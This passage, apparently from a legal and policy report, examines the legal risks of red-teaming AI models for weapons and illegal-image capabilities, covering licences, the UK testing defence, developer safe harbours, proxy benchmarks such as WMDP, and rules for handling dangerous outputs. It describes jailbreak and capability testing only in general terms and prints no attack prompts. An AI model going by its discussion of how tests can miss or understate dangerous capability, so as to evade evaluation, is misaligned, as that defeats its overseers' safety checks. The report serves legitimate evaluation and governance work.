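The table ranks six kinds of protection, strongest first, by how confident a tester can be before starting that nobody will punish them for the test.

| Protection | What it covers | Who can get it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption in the law itself | Conduct that fits the exemption's wording | Anyone whose facts fit, though some exemptions are only for universities or officials | No wait |
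| Licence obtained beforehand | Named people, material and acts | Usually an organisation that can show it will keep the material secure | A month or more for a first US export authorisation |
| Testing by or for a government body | Whatever the law in question lets that body and its helpers do | The body, and the people it chooses to work with | No fixed period |
| Defence at trial | One offence, or a small group of them | Any defendant with the right facts | Decided only after a charge |
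| Prosecutor's discretion | The decision whether to charge | Nobody can demand it | Nothing to apply for |
| Developer's contractual promise | The developer's own right to sue or to close accounts | Researchers who keep to the developer's conditions | Immediate if the developer has published it |

The stronger protections are often unavailable. No official can license someone to hold bomb-making instructions under section 58 of the Terrorism Act, so a British tester has to rely on the defence of reasonable excuse at trial. In New South Wales, the research defence for printable gun files covers only people who already have the Attorney General's written approval, so a team there has to apply before testing or leave the question out.

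A tester that relies on an exemption risks misreading it. For example, a company that uses the export exclusion for published information decides for itself that every statement in a transcript is public. If it is wrong, it has exported without a licence. A cautious company may therefore apply for a licence it thinks it doesn't need, or ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for an advisory opinion.

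Licences suit AI tests less well than most exports, because the applicant has to describe the information before the model has produced it. A licence for general know-how about a pathogen may not cover an answer that explains how to modify it. The application should describe the most sensitive answer the team can foresee, and the team should stop sharing results if the model produces anything more sensitive.

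Prosecutors' discretion ranks low partly because prosecutors can change their minds after the test is over. England sets no time limit for prosecuting an offence as serious as section 58, so a tester who relies on that discretion depends on future prosecutors as well as present ones.

### What a government agreement gives a tester

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, both test private companies' models. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

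Such an agreement is between an institute and a developer, so a private testing firm that isn't a party gets no rights from it. If the institute or the developer hires the firm, the firm gets permission to use the model and good evidence of an honest purpose, which would help it show a reasonable excuse. Neither institute has the power to let the firm break a criminal law or export without a licence.

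No statute appears to give either institute an immunity it could share with a private tester. The best American evidence is a letter of 27 October 2025 to the White House science office, in which OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked the government to work with Congress on "liability protections" for companies that partner with CAISI (Lehane, 2025). The request suggests that partners had none. The example in the letter was an exemption from state laws on frontier model safety, which would release companies from duties such as those in California's SB 53 but would not protect someone who holds a dangerous transcript.

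In the UK, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* includes a legal protection that a public body can share. The Act's new offence on generators of child sexual abuse images, which is not yet in force, has a defence for Ofcom, the communications regulator, and for people whom Ofcom engages or who assist its online safety work. The intelligence agencies also have a defence, but Parliament did not name AISI.

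AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes creating or possessing such material as illegal "in all contexts" and mentions no exception for AISI. The phrase is slightly too strong, because the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* refers to defences for Ofcom and the intelligence agencies modelled on a 1978 Act. But if AISI had its own immunity, its document would have been an obvious place to mention it.

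An encouraging email from AISI or CAISI staff gives limited protection against prosecution. In 2006 the Court of Appeal ruled on the case of the preacher Abu Hamza, whose convictions included one under section 58. It said that courts were unlikely to stop a prosecution unless the people in charge of the investigation or prosecution had clearly promised not to bring one and the defendant had relied on that promise. Those people would normally be the police or the Crown Prosecution Service, not AISI. American courts have sometimes protected people who reasonably relied on an official's statement that their conduct was lawful, but the official generally has to be responsible for the law in question. CAISI and BIS belong to the same department, but only BIS administers export controls.

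Working for a government protects a company where a statute provides for it. Both US export regimes exempt some transfers that a company makes under a contract with a federal agency or at the agency's written direction. Australia's 2026 offences on weapon-making material include an exception for people who assist officials. A firm that tests for an agency should ask for a contract that names the transfers and the people who will receive them, because a general statement of cooperation may not meet the terms of an exemption. The National Nuclear Security Administration's work with Anthropic avoids much of the problem because the agency's own specialists handle the secrets.

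### The UK's technology testing defence

The closest thing to official permission for testing AI models on illegal material is a British scheme that covers sexual images. A developer that tests its image generator's safeguards by asking for a child abuse image may commit a crime if the safeguards fail. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that wanted to run such tests, described this problem in *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025). Someone in London who tests a model for bomb-making instructions has a similar difficulty, although section 58 at least lets them argue that they had a reasonable excuse.

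**The scheme does not protect anyone yet.** Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, only lets the Secretary of State create defences by regulation. As of 5 December 2026, ministers appear to have made no such regulations. Under section 252, both Houses of Parliament must first approve a draft. Ministers must also consult the Scottish Ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice about any part that falls within devolved powers. A Scottish parliamentary committee questioned both governments about the scheme in January 2026, according to the Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). The committee generally holds that the Scottish Parliament should be able to scrutinise laws made in devolved areas, but the Act requires only consultation.

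Once regulations exist, the Secretary of State can authorise particular people to carry out "technology testing activities". These include investigating whether someone built or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and testing whether it could be used that way. The wording covers both a test and activities "in connection with" it, so it could protect someone who stores or grades the results. It could also cover holding a specially adapted model.

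The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) named AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers, and officials could also qualify. AISI expected the government to authorise only "a small number of organisations", and said it would help the Home Office consult experts on the conditions, which are meant to stop material leaking, limit the testing and protect researchers' wellbeing. Parliament will not vote on individual authorisations.

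The regulations may let the Secretary of State change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and charge fees to recover the scheme's costs. They may also make it a crime to breach a condition, punishable only with a fine. A tester who goes outside the authorisation might also lose the defence to the underlying offence, which can carry a prison sentence. The Act leaves it to the regulations to settle whether the defence still applies in that case, and who must prove that a test was within the authorisation's terms.

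Section 112 lists the offences the defence can cover. They include making or possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography, creating fake intimate images of adults, publishing obscene articles and sending indecent messages. One of them, possessing a manual on child abuse, concerns written advice. None of the listed offences concerns weapons, terrorism or exports, so a weapons tester could not use the defence even if the regulations were in force.

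### Whether ministers could extend it to weapons information

Section 112(5) lets the Secretary of State amend the list of offences by regulation, and it does not limit the subject of those offences. The other definitions would fit some weapons offences fairly easily. "Prohibited material" means anything in relation to which someone can commit a listed offence, which could include a section 58 document. A minister could therefore argue that adding section 58 needs only one new line in the list, approved by both Houses.

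The context counts against this reading. Parliament put the power in a part of the Act about sexual offences, under the heading "Obscenity etc offences". The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), which explained the power to Parliament, said that ministers needed it to keep the list up to date with changes to the law on "prohibited images", for example if a future Act created a new image offence but accidentally left it off the list. The memorandum did not suggest that ministers might add offences on another subject.

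The Bill's history supports this. An earlier draft let ministers authorise tests only for generators of child abuse images. When the government wanted to include extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, it proposed new clauses rather than leaving the change to later regulations. *Crime and Policing Bill* (Hanson, 2025), a letter from a Home Office minister to a fellow peer, announced the clauses on 12 November 2025.

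Courts also read powers of this kind narrowly. The UK government acknowledged that section 112(5) is a Henry VIII power, meaning one that lets ministers amend an Act of Parliament. In a 2016 case brought by the charity Public Law Project, the Supreme Court held that ministers could not use such a power to deny legal aid to people who failed a residence test. It said that courts should interpret these powers restrictively when their scope is in doubt. Regulations that go beyond the power would be invalid even if both Houses approved them.

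A court would therefore probably reject an attempt to add section 58 by regulation, although the literal wording could support the opposite view. Parliament could remove the doubt with a short Act. Export offences would fit the scheme less well, because they mostly penalise sending information to the wrong person rather than creating or holding prohibited material.

An extension could also weaken the defence of testers outside the scheme. At present, an independent researcher charged under section 58 can say that no official route was available. If an authorisation scheme existed, the prosecutor could ask why the researcher had not applied, and a jury might find the excuse less reasonable. Legislators could address this by stating that the scheme does not affect other defences.

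### OpenAI's request for general export authorisations

In a letter, Lehane instead asked BIS and the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls to issue general authorisations for exports and deemed exports connected with safety work on CBRN and "other sensitive domains". A general authorisation would let a company share controlled information with any "vetted personnel" without applying for a licence each time. Alternatively, the agencies could confirm that such work needs no authorisation.

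Lehane also asked the Justice Department to give "responsible AI companies" immunity for child-safety tests, but not for weapons tests. The difference makes sense under American law, which has no general federal offence of possessing weapon instructions. The main obstacle to an ordinary biological or chemical test is therefore the licence needed to share results with foreign staff. OpenAI's request would not address Restricted Data or an employee who opens the transcript in London.

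The main argument for a general authorisation is that companies could use foreign experts without waiting for a licence. It would make a modest difference for biological information sent to close allies under the EAR, and a much larger one under ITAR.

One objection is that companies could abuse the authorisation. The request covers "safety work", which is broader than testing. An expert who corrects a model's answers about a pathogen may be helping to build a filter or to make the next model better at biology, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to describe both as safety work.

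A general authorisation would also weaken control over dangerous material. When a company applies for a licence, officials can examine the recipient before any information is shared, whereas under a general authorisation they might learn about a bad choice only afterwards. Lehane did not say who would vet the staff or to what standard. The request on child safety was stricter, requiring "strict containment" and protocols cleared by the Justice Department or a reputable outside body. It is odd to ask for looser conditions on nerve agents than on images, though the agencies could add their own conditions. The UK government kept the option of prosecuting authorised testers because it was worried that they might ignore safety conditions.

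Finally, an authorisation could favour large companies. They have lawyers, secure systems and contacts with officials, so they could more easily show that their staff are vetted. An independent researcher has no model to offer CAISI and no department to vet staff, although Lehane argued that closer work with CAISI would help companies "of all sizes". The British scheme could also favour large companies, since it may charge fees and authorise only a few organisations.

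These objections justify narrowing the proposal, but not leaving the rules as they are. The agencies could limit an authorisation to testing and safeguards, require a list of recipients and a log of what each received, and let universities and non-profits apply. As a smaller step, BIS could give the confirmation about section 744.6 that Bloomfield and colleagues requested, which would address the fear of prosecution without letting any additional information leave the country. Unless an agency grants the broader request, the ordinary licensing rules apply.

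### Why a developer's safe harbour does not bind prosecutors

Developers' terms of service often forbid the prompts that independent researchers need for safety tests. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers make two public promises. Under the "legal safe harbor", a developer would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. Under the "technical safe harbor", it would promise reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, with independent review of research proposals and a way to appeal suspensions.

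In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covers, avoid harming users, and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publishing them would break the law. The developer would not have the final say on whether someone had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues thought this was the most important condition, because Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves at the time.

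These promises bind only the developer that makes them. A company can give up its own right to sue, but it cannot stop the state from bringing a criminal case. Longpre and colleagues state that their proposal covers civil liability, not criminal liability. They suggest that governments create separate safe harbours for testing models on illegal content, which might need a statute.

The distinction is slightly less clear for computer crime. The main US computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, penalises access without authorisation. Under the proposal, the developer would declare that it considers the research authorised, which would also make a criminal charge under the Act much harder to prove. The declaration would not have that effect under a weapons law, because the developer's permission has no bearing on whether possessing bomb-making instructions is legal.

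The proposal also doesn't protect researchers whose work "is already illegal". If a transcript breaches an export rule or a terrorism law, the developer could withdraw its promise just as the researcher faces a criminal investigation. A researcher who tests for weapons knowledge should ask the developer for a written agreement that names the subject and states what happens if the model produces controlled information.

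The Justice Department's policy against charging good-faith security research does not clearly protect people who test models for weapons knowledge. As Longpre and colleagues quote it, the policy defines such research as testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability". A jailbreak might count as a flaw, but asking a model what it knows about toxins is harder to describe that way. Longpre and colleagues propose a wider definition that includes any behaviour a developer's usage policy forbids, but their proposal does not change the department's policy.

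The promises are still useful. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice have since accepted a similar duty not to retaliate against independent evaluators. Under the 2024 proposal, if someone else took legal action against a researcher, the developer would also make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. A letter saying so could help persuade a prosecutor not to bring charges, or a jury to accept that the researcher had a reasonable excuse.

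### How likely enforcement is

Testers arguably worry too much about prosecution. Many of the most serious offences require a hostile purpose, criminal export charges require a wilful violation, and a section 58 prosecution needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. Large developers have also described their biological and chemical tests in public reports for years, so a prosecutor who wanted to make an example of someone could easily have found a candidate. The prosecutor would then have had to explain to a jury why the defendant deserved punishment for checking that a product was safe.

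The reprisals against AI researchers that Longpre and colleagues describe are also much less severe than prison. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney did so most often, and repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied films and other works. Longpre and colleagues thought OpenAI often enforced its usage rules laxly. The most direct legal threat they report came from Midjourney, which changed its terms of service to threaten suspension or legal action over research into copyright infringement. In a copyright case, OpenAI argued that the *New York Times* had in effect hacked its model to gather evidence.

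These facts are only partly reassuring. The suspensions date from before March 2024, and few were obviously related to weapons. Public information about enforcement is also incomplete, because an export agency can close a self-reported case without announcing a penalty, and police can search a home without charging anyone. A tester might therefore face an expensive investigation that never appears in a list of prosecutions.

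The evidence that the law deters testing is stronger than the evidence that it punishes testers. The evidence of deterrence is strongest for sexual images. AISI reported that most companies had relied on "indirect and imperfect methods" because direct tests were illegal. A speaker in a House of Lords debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), said testers faced "significant legal jeopardy". The government accepted the point and changed the law. But the sexual-image offences leave testers much less room to test lawfully than most weapons laws do, so the law is unlikely to deter an ordinary chemistry test as much.

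The evidence is thinner for other subjects. Longpre and colleagues drew on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, who reported delaying projects, sharing results only with close contacts and choosing less sensitive subjects. This was not a neutral sample, because these people felt strongly about the problem. It could also understate the effect, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, because it left out anyone the uncertainty had discouraged from starting. OpenAI's complaint about licensing is also useful evidence, though the company had an interest in lighter regulation.

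This suggests that the law narrows or slows tests for weapons knowledge more often than it stops them. For example, a developer may leave a foreign toxicologist off the team, or an academic may study harmless jailbreaks instead of dangerous ones, and outsiders would not know which questions they had left out.

The likely consequences also depend on the tester. A large developer is more likely to face a licensing delay or a civil export inquiry than a criminal trial. An independent researcher is more likely to lose an account, but is also at greater risk of arrest, as happened to the two men at Nottingham. This is because there may be no employer or agency to explain the files. Such a researcher gains most from getting the developer's written agreement, and approval from a supervisor or ethics committee, before testing starts.

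## Designing the test to reduce legal exposure

A team without a licence or an applicable exemption can still change its test to reduce its legal exposure. It can choose different questions, a different form of answer, fewer readers or another location. Most of these changes also make the result less informative, so the team should work out what it will lose before making them.

### What to ask

Proxy questions cover harmless or published material instead of the dangerous subject itself. A model that answers them well probably has some of the ability that worries the tester. For example, a tester concerned about a dangerous bacterium might ask how to fix a failed experiment on a harmless one. Any biologist could use the answer, so section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act is unlikely to cover it. US export controls probably don't cover it either, because the know-how isn't specific to a listed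 pathogen.

A model's score on a harmless bacterium may overstate or understate what it knows about the dangerous one that bacterium stands in for. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, point out that there is less public information on laboratory work with dangerous, controlled bacteria, but a lot on their past use as weapons. This argument is reasonable, but it rests on what the training data probably contains, not on a measured difference in what models know.

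The team can also take every question and answer from published sources. Recording the source of each gives the team good evidence that the public-information exclusion in export law applies, although for nuclear subjects even a selection of unclassified facts can be classified. The scientific drawback is that the model may have memorised the same sources in training. The team can reduce this problem, and keep the legal protection, by using papers published after the model's training ended.

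The most informative questions often have no published answer. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) contains 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, developed with dozens of expert virologists. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, consider this test much more informative about real risk than other tests, partly because its answers were meant to be impossible to find online. The public-information exclusion would therefore not protect much of the answer key. Many entries may fall outside export control anyway, because they apply equally to ordinary viruses, but someone would have to check them one by one.

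### The WMDP benchmark

The best-known test built from proxy questions is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *The WMDP Benchmark* that it cost more than $200,000 to develop. The conference version of the paper lists 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 concern biology, 408 chemistry, and the rest cybersecurity. None covers nuclear or radiological weapons.

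Li and colleagues tested for knowledge that is a precursor to weapons knowledge, closely related to it or a component of it. For instance, they asked about published research on enhancing pathogens instead of asking how to design a new one. They also left some gaps on purpose, adding no further questions on how someone would release a pandemic pathogen because they considered the information too sensitive.

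The filtering had three stages. Subject experts flagged questions they thought sensitive, and the team removed all of them. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question. Finally, outside lawyers helped the team assess the release against ITAR and the EAR. This order is sensible because the worst material had been removed before the lawyers reviewed the set. But a private legal review is not a government ruling, and this one covered only the questions the team released. A tester who adds questions, or asks a model to explain its choices at length, needs a new review.

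Models now do well on WMDP, where guessing would give 25 percent. In 2024 Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a slightly larger draft of the question set. The table compares GPT-4's scores with those in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, Amazon's *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers Llama 4 Maverick.

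| Model | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2024) | 81.6% | 59.7% |
| Nova 2.0 Lite | about 82% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% |
| Grok 4.6, without its production safeguards | 90.0% | 85.3% |

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives chemistry scores between 58.6 and 78.2 percent for the models it compares, with GLM-5.3 at the top. Small differences between models mean little because there are only 408 chemistry questions, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* has a margin of error of more than four percentage points either way. The biology questions also have little room left to separate strong models. Grok 4.5 scored 90.9 percent on them, slightly more than its successor.

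### What form the answer takes

WMDP's multiple-choice format lowers the legal risk as much as its subject matter does. The software usually compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four options and counts the highest as the model's answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Testers then have no dangerous output to possess or share, and need to protect only the questions and the answer key.

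However, choosing the right option is easier than producing the answer, and a multiple-choice test doesn't show whether a model can combine facts into a plan. A tester can at least make a correct guess less likely. In one version of the virology test, the model has to identify every true statement in a list of four to ten, though its output is still only a few letters. Random guessing on a list of ten would succeed about once in a thousand tries.

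Results from xAI suggest that the choice of question format can affect whether a model appears to have improved. Between versions 4.5 and 4.6, Grok's score rose from 71.1 to 80.7 percent on multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, but fell from 87.0 to 79.6 percent on open-ended questions that ask for the main mistake in a laboratory procedure. The two sets also differ in content, so format may not explain the whole difference. Still, a tester who ran only the multiple-choice set would have missed the decline.

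If the team needs long written answers, it can have a second model grade each one and software delete the text immediately afterwards. That way, no foreign colleague reads the answers and nobody possesses a file of them. Amazon used a model to grade an 800-sample test on laboratory protocols.

Having software grade the answers without saving them gives only limited protection. Under Australia's 2026 offences, a prompt that solicits weapon instructions may be illegal whatever happens to the reply. If the grading model runs on another company's servers, that company receives the answers and may keep them in its logs. The team should therefore run the grading model on its own machines and check that no other software is saving the text.

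Discarding the answers also means that nobody can check the grades later or find out why a score suddenly rose. Experts can check the grading model beforehand on harmless answers, but it may be less reliable on dangerous ones. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice must still keep some outputs for their reports, but how long to keep other outputs is a separate decision.

### Who sees the material

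An American team can avoid deemed exports by letting only US persons read controlled material. It should not require US citizenship, because an employer that excludes permanent residents or protected refugees without a legal requirement may violate federal employment discrimination law. In Britain, sharing a file within one office is rarely an export, so a nationality limit achieves much less and may also be unlawful discrimination.

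The loss of accuracy depends on which experts the team has to exclude. For their pilot, Ackerman and colleagues needed 15 experts, including microbiologists, biosecurity specialists and people who understood the covert operations of terrorists and states. Each expert rated roughly 200 to 400 answers. A team that had to exclude a third of a group like this would either overload the others or have fewer people check each answer.

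Dividing the material among staff is often easier than excluding people. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) withheld most answer keys from the authors who collected the data. They did this to protect the study's integrity, but it also reduces the number of people who hold both a question and its confirmed answer. Similarly, a foreign toxicologist could write and check the harmless questions while US persons read the sensitive outputs.

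A developer can ask a cleared government team to test the model on the most sensitive questions, as Anthropic did with the National Nuclear Security Administration. But the company's engineers then see only a summary, so they may not know which answers were dangerous or what to fix.

Ho and Berg argue that outside testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, may also deserve more trust because companies have an incentive to test too little or under-report what they find. But they found that outside tests happened less often than companies' own, and that outside testers might not get the newest models before release. A developer that relies on a government team may have to choose between delaying a release and going ahead without the result.

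### Where the test runs

A team that keeps the model, the files and the graders in one country has fewer laws to check. It can choose the location to suit the type of weapon, for example by keeping printable gun designs off servers in New South Wales. Running a downloaded model on an offline computer keeps the answers out of other companies' logs, and it may reduce the legal risk under Australia's 2026 offence of possessing weapon-making material.

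A model tested offline can't use web search or other online tools. This hardly matters for a multiple-choice test, but it can completely change the result of a task with many steps.

Suppose a company gives its models an offline test with four options per question, and runs a fuller test only on those that score at least 80 percent. Model A scores 70 percent, so the company releases it. A quarter of the model's guesses are right, so it can answer about 60 percent of the questions without guessing and gains the other 10 points by luck.

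The fuller test would have been a ten-step task with web search, in which a single mistake ruins the attempt. If the model gets 60 percent of steps right from memory and can look up nine out of ten facts it doesn't know, searching adds another 36 percent, for a total of 96 percent. Its chance of completing all ten steps is 0.96 to the tenth power, or about 66 percent. If the company considers anything above 20 percent dangerous, its proxy has passed a model that the fuller test would have flagged.

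A proxy test can also overstate a model's danger. Suppose Model B scores 90 percent because it has memorised the papers behind the questions. In the ten-step task, which has no answer options, it gets only 60 percent of the steps right, even with web search. It would complete fewer than one attempt in a hundred, despite being rated the more dangerous model on the proxy test. A real model can sometimes notice and repair its mistakes, but the example shows why a score on separate questions is weak evidence of how well a model would do on a long task.

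### A virology benchmark and a laboratory trial

Two kinds of biological test, both using AI models from 2025, suggested very different levels of danger. On the *Virology Capabilities Test*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent and outperformed 94 percent of the experts. Grok 4.6 has since scored 67.4 percent.

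In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied what beginners could do in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the rest had only the internet. Participants worked with a virus common in gene therapy instead of a dangerous one, which made the trial a laboratory equivalent of a proxy question.

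Four people with AI models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with a success rate of 68.8 percent against 55.3 percent, and generally got further through the procedures. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

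The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline result suggests. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to finish. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they separated steps that an attacker would have to combine.

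Zhang and colleagues ran a third kind of human trial, in which beginners solved biology problems on a computer. Access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On the virology test, they scored 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it, which was above the experts' average. The models often scored even higher on their own, which suggests that many participants didn't know how to use them well.

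The three results are compatible because a model can give correct solutions to laboratory problems while a beginner fails to ask the right question, trusts a wrong answer or lacks the manual skill to follow a good one. In the laboratory trial, the models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and materials for one of the tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A developer worried about beginners would learn most from this trial, but the virology test may be the better guide for one worried about trained scientists, who can recognise a wrong answer and already have the manual skills.

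### Whether a legally safe test misses the danger

Critics of these designs can argue that lawyers remove the questions the test most needs. Export controls and terrorism laws apply most clearly to specific, practical information that is hard to find elsewhere. Developers most need to know whether a model can supply that information, and a test without questions about it may never reveal this.

Li and colleagues have the most direct evidence that questions safe to publish can substitute for more sensitive ones. While filtering WMDP, they removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish and kept them as a private set. They tested two open-weight models on these questions before and after applying a technique for removing hazardous knowledge. Each model scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, so the public set seemed to be a reasonable substitute.

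This result is encouraging but narrow. The two models were small ones from 2023, and the private questions were also multiple-choice. Removing the most sensitive questions made little difference to quiz scores, but that doesn't show that the scores predict whether a model can help with a long and difficult project. To make the comparison, Li and colleagues also had to keep the questions they considered too dangerous to release. Anyone who checks a safe test this way has to hold some dangerous material, which creates the legal risk that the safe test was meant to avoid.

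The human trials offer some evidence on harder tasks, where the proxies seem to exaggerate the danger from beginners. Models that beat most experts on virology questions did not give beginners a clear advantage in the laboratory. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Their trial used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have overtaken, and the participants had only four hours of training in how to use them.

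No public study appears to have given the same current models both a legally safe proxy test and a classified test, then published how well the proxy results predicted the classified ones. Government teams may have made that comparison, but outsiders can't see it. There also seems to be no public trial like that of Hong and colleagues for chemical or nuclear work, so the evidence for proxies in those fields rests mostly on analogy with biology.

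Ho and Berg cautiously conclude from the evidence on biology that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. This rule is sensible for a model that works from memory alone. As the example of Model A shows, it is less reliable for a model with search and other tools, which can look up what it failed to answer.

Li and colleagues suggest using WMDP as a first stage, followed by fuller tests by human experts if the model scores high. This could spare the developer of a small model much legal risk, provided it also tests the model with the tools that users will have. It would help the developers of the strongest models much less, because a model that scores 90 percent on the biology questions will always reach the second stage, where the developer needs written answers, expert graders and probably a licence or a government partner.

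## Storing, sharing and publishing the results

Testers remain legally exposed after testing ends. They still possess every answer they saved, so under section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act they need a reasonable excuse for as long as they keep it. A report that quotes an answer may count as an export when a foreign colleague opens it. Publishing a paper communicates its contents to everyone, including people whose purposes the team cannot check.

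Under the EAR, a team can commit a second violation by how it responds to the first. BIS's *Part 764*, in the text current to 10 December 2025, forbids anyone to store, forward, conceal or dispose of an item if they know that an export violation has occurred in connection with it. Suppose a tester learns that a foreign colleague has read a controlled transcript without a licence. Forwarding the transcript to the team could then be a second violation. On a literal reading, so could deleting it or leaving it on the server. A company that discloses the first violation can ask for permission to keep handling the file, so it should call a lawyer before doing anything else with it.

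### Handling rules

| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| List everyone who may open the outputs, with their nationality and the reason they need access | A foreign reader may receive an export, and someone with no need for a file has a weaker excuse for holding it |
| Store questions, answer keys and outputs separately, away from ordinary work | A thief or careless colleague is less likely to get a question with its confirmed answer |
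| Log each time someone opens, copies or downloads a file | The log can show that a person with permission never opened it |
| Set a deletion date before the test starts | A reasonable excuse may expire when the work is finished |
| Delete backups and outside graders' copies too, and record the deletion | People may still possess a file they can recover |

An access log should identify each file by number and leave out its text. Otherwise the log becomes another copy of the dangerous material, often on a server that more people can open.

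Most test materials do not need this much protection. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of control for biological data. The vast majority of the data would fall in the lowest level, which has no restrictions. A testing team could similarly leave scores, refusals and harmless answers in ordinary storage. Staff are more likely to follow strict rules that cover only a few files.

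For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a "trusted research environment", where researchers work on a secure system and can take out only results that someone has checked. Health researchers in England and the United States already use such systems. An outside grader could log in, read the answers and take away only the scores, which would leave fewer copies to track. But a foreign grader who reads controlled text on screen has received it, so the company may still need a licence.

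### Technology control plans

Universities and defence firms already use the technology control plans that Just Security recommends for AI developers. A typical plan identifies the controlled material and the person responsible for it. It states who may use the material, in which rooms and on which machines. Everyone allowed to use it signs to confirm that they understand the rules.

These plans usually start with material the company has already classified, such as a drawing. In an AI test, the controlled material may not exist until the model writes it. The plan therefore needs a holding folder, open only to US persons, where new outputs stay until someone decides whether they are controlled.

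Making that decision for 5,000 answers would take one person about two and a half years, even at one hour each. A team can save time by sorting the questions first and treating every answer to a sensitive question as controlled. This will restrict some harmless answers, but it is more realistic than reviewing every answer.

A plan helps a company follow the rules and show that it took care, but it is not a licence. An agency may require a plan as a condition of a licence.

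### Deleting dangerous text without destroying evidence

Deleting results early ends possession and leaves less to steal, but other laws may require the team to keep records. The EAR require companies to keep records of export transactions for five years. California's SB 53 lets developers redact their published safety documents for reasons such as public safety and national security, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice need sample outputs for their reports.

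These duties generally don't require a company to keep every transcript. The team can keep the prompts, scores, settings and exact model version, and a cryptographic hash of each answer it deletes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if the file does. Anyone who later reruns a prompt on the same downloaded model can compare hashes to check whether the answer is identical. This works badly for hosted models, because developers update or retire them and answers often vary between runs, so the team may need to keep a small random sample of their outputs.

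The right retention period depends on the country. One reasonable default is to delete most of the sensitive outputs within 30 days of grading, keep the sample until the developer and any regulator have finished with it, and keep the scores and access logs for five years. Independent researchers may need the sample until a journal has reviewed their paper, and they should record that reason.

Routine deletion has to stop when an investigation or lawsuit becomes likely. Under US federal law, destroying a document to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation has not started. A team can explain a missing transcript more easily if it deleted everything on a schedule set before the test than if it deleted one alarming transcript the day after a regulator called.

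A duty to preserve evidence does not make possession lawful. The lawyer should keep as few copies as possible and, if possessing the file may be an offence, ask the police or the relevant agency how to hand it over. Preserving evidence on legal advice seems a strong excuse under section 58, though no court appears to have considered that excuse for an AI transcript.

### When an answer looks secret or controlled

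Anyone who sees such an answer should follow these steps:

1. Stop the test, including any automatic follow-up questions. Asking the model to confirm or improve the answer could make it more dangerous.
2. Restrict the file to as few people as possible, and pause automatic grading and copying. Do not delete it yet.
3. Do not forward the text, paste it into another model or ask an outside expert whether it is correct. Refer to it by file number and general subject.
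4. Call a lawyer who knows the relevant law, without attaching the file.
5. Have the lawyer ask the right authority how to deliver the material before anyone sends it.

The lawyer needs to act quickly because the right response depends on the material. A grader in New South Wales who receives an unsolicited gun file needs to get rid of it, while a possible nuclear secret needs to stay where it is until the US Energy Department gives instructions.

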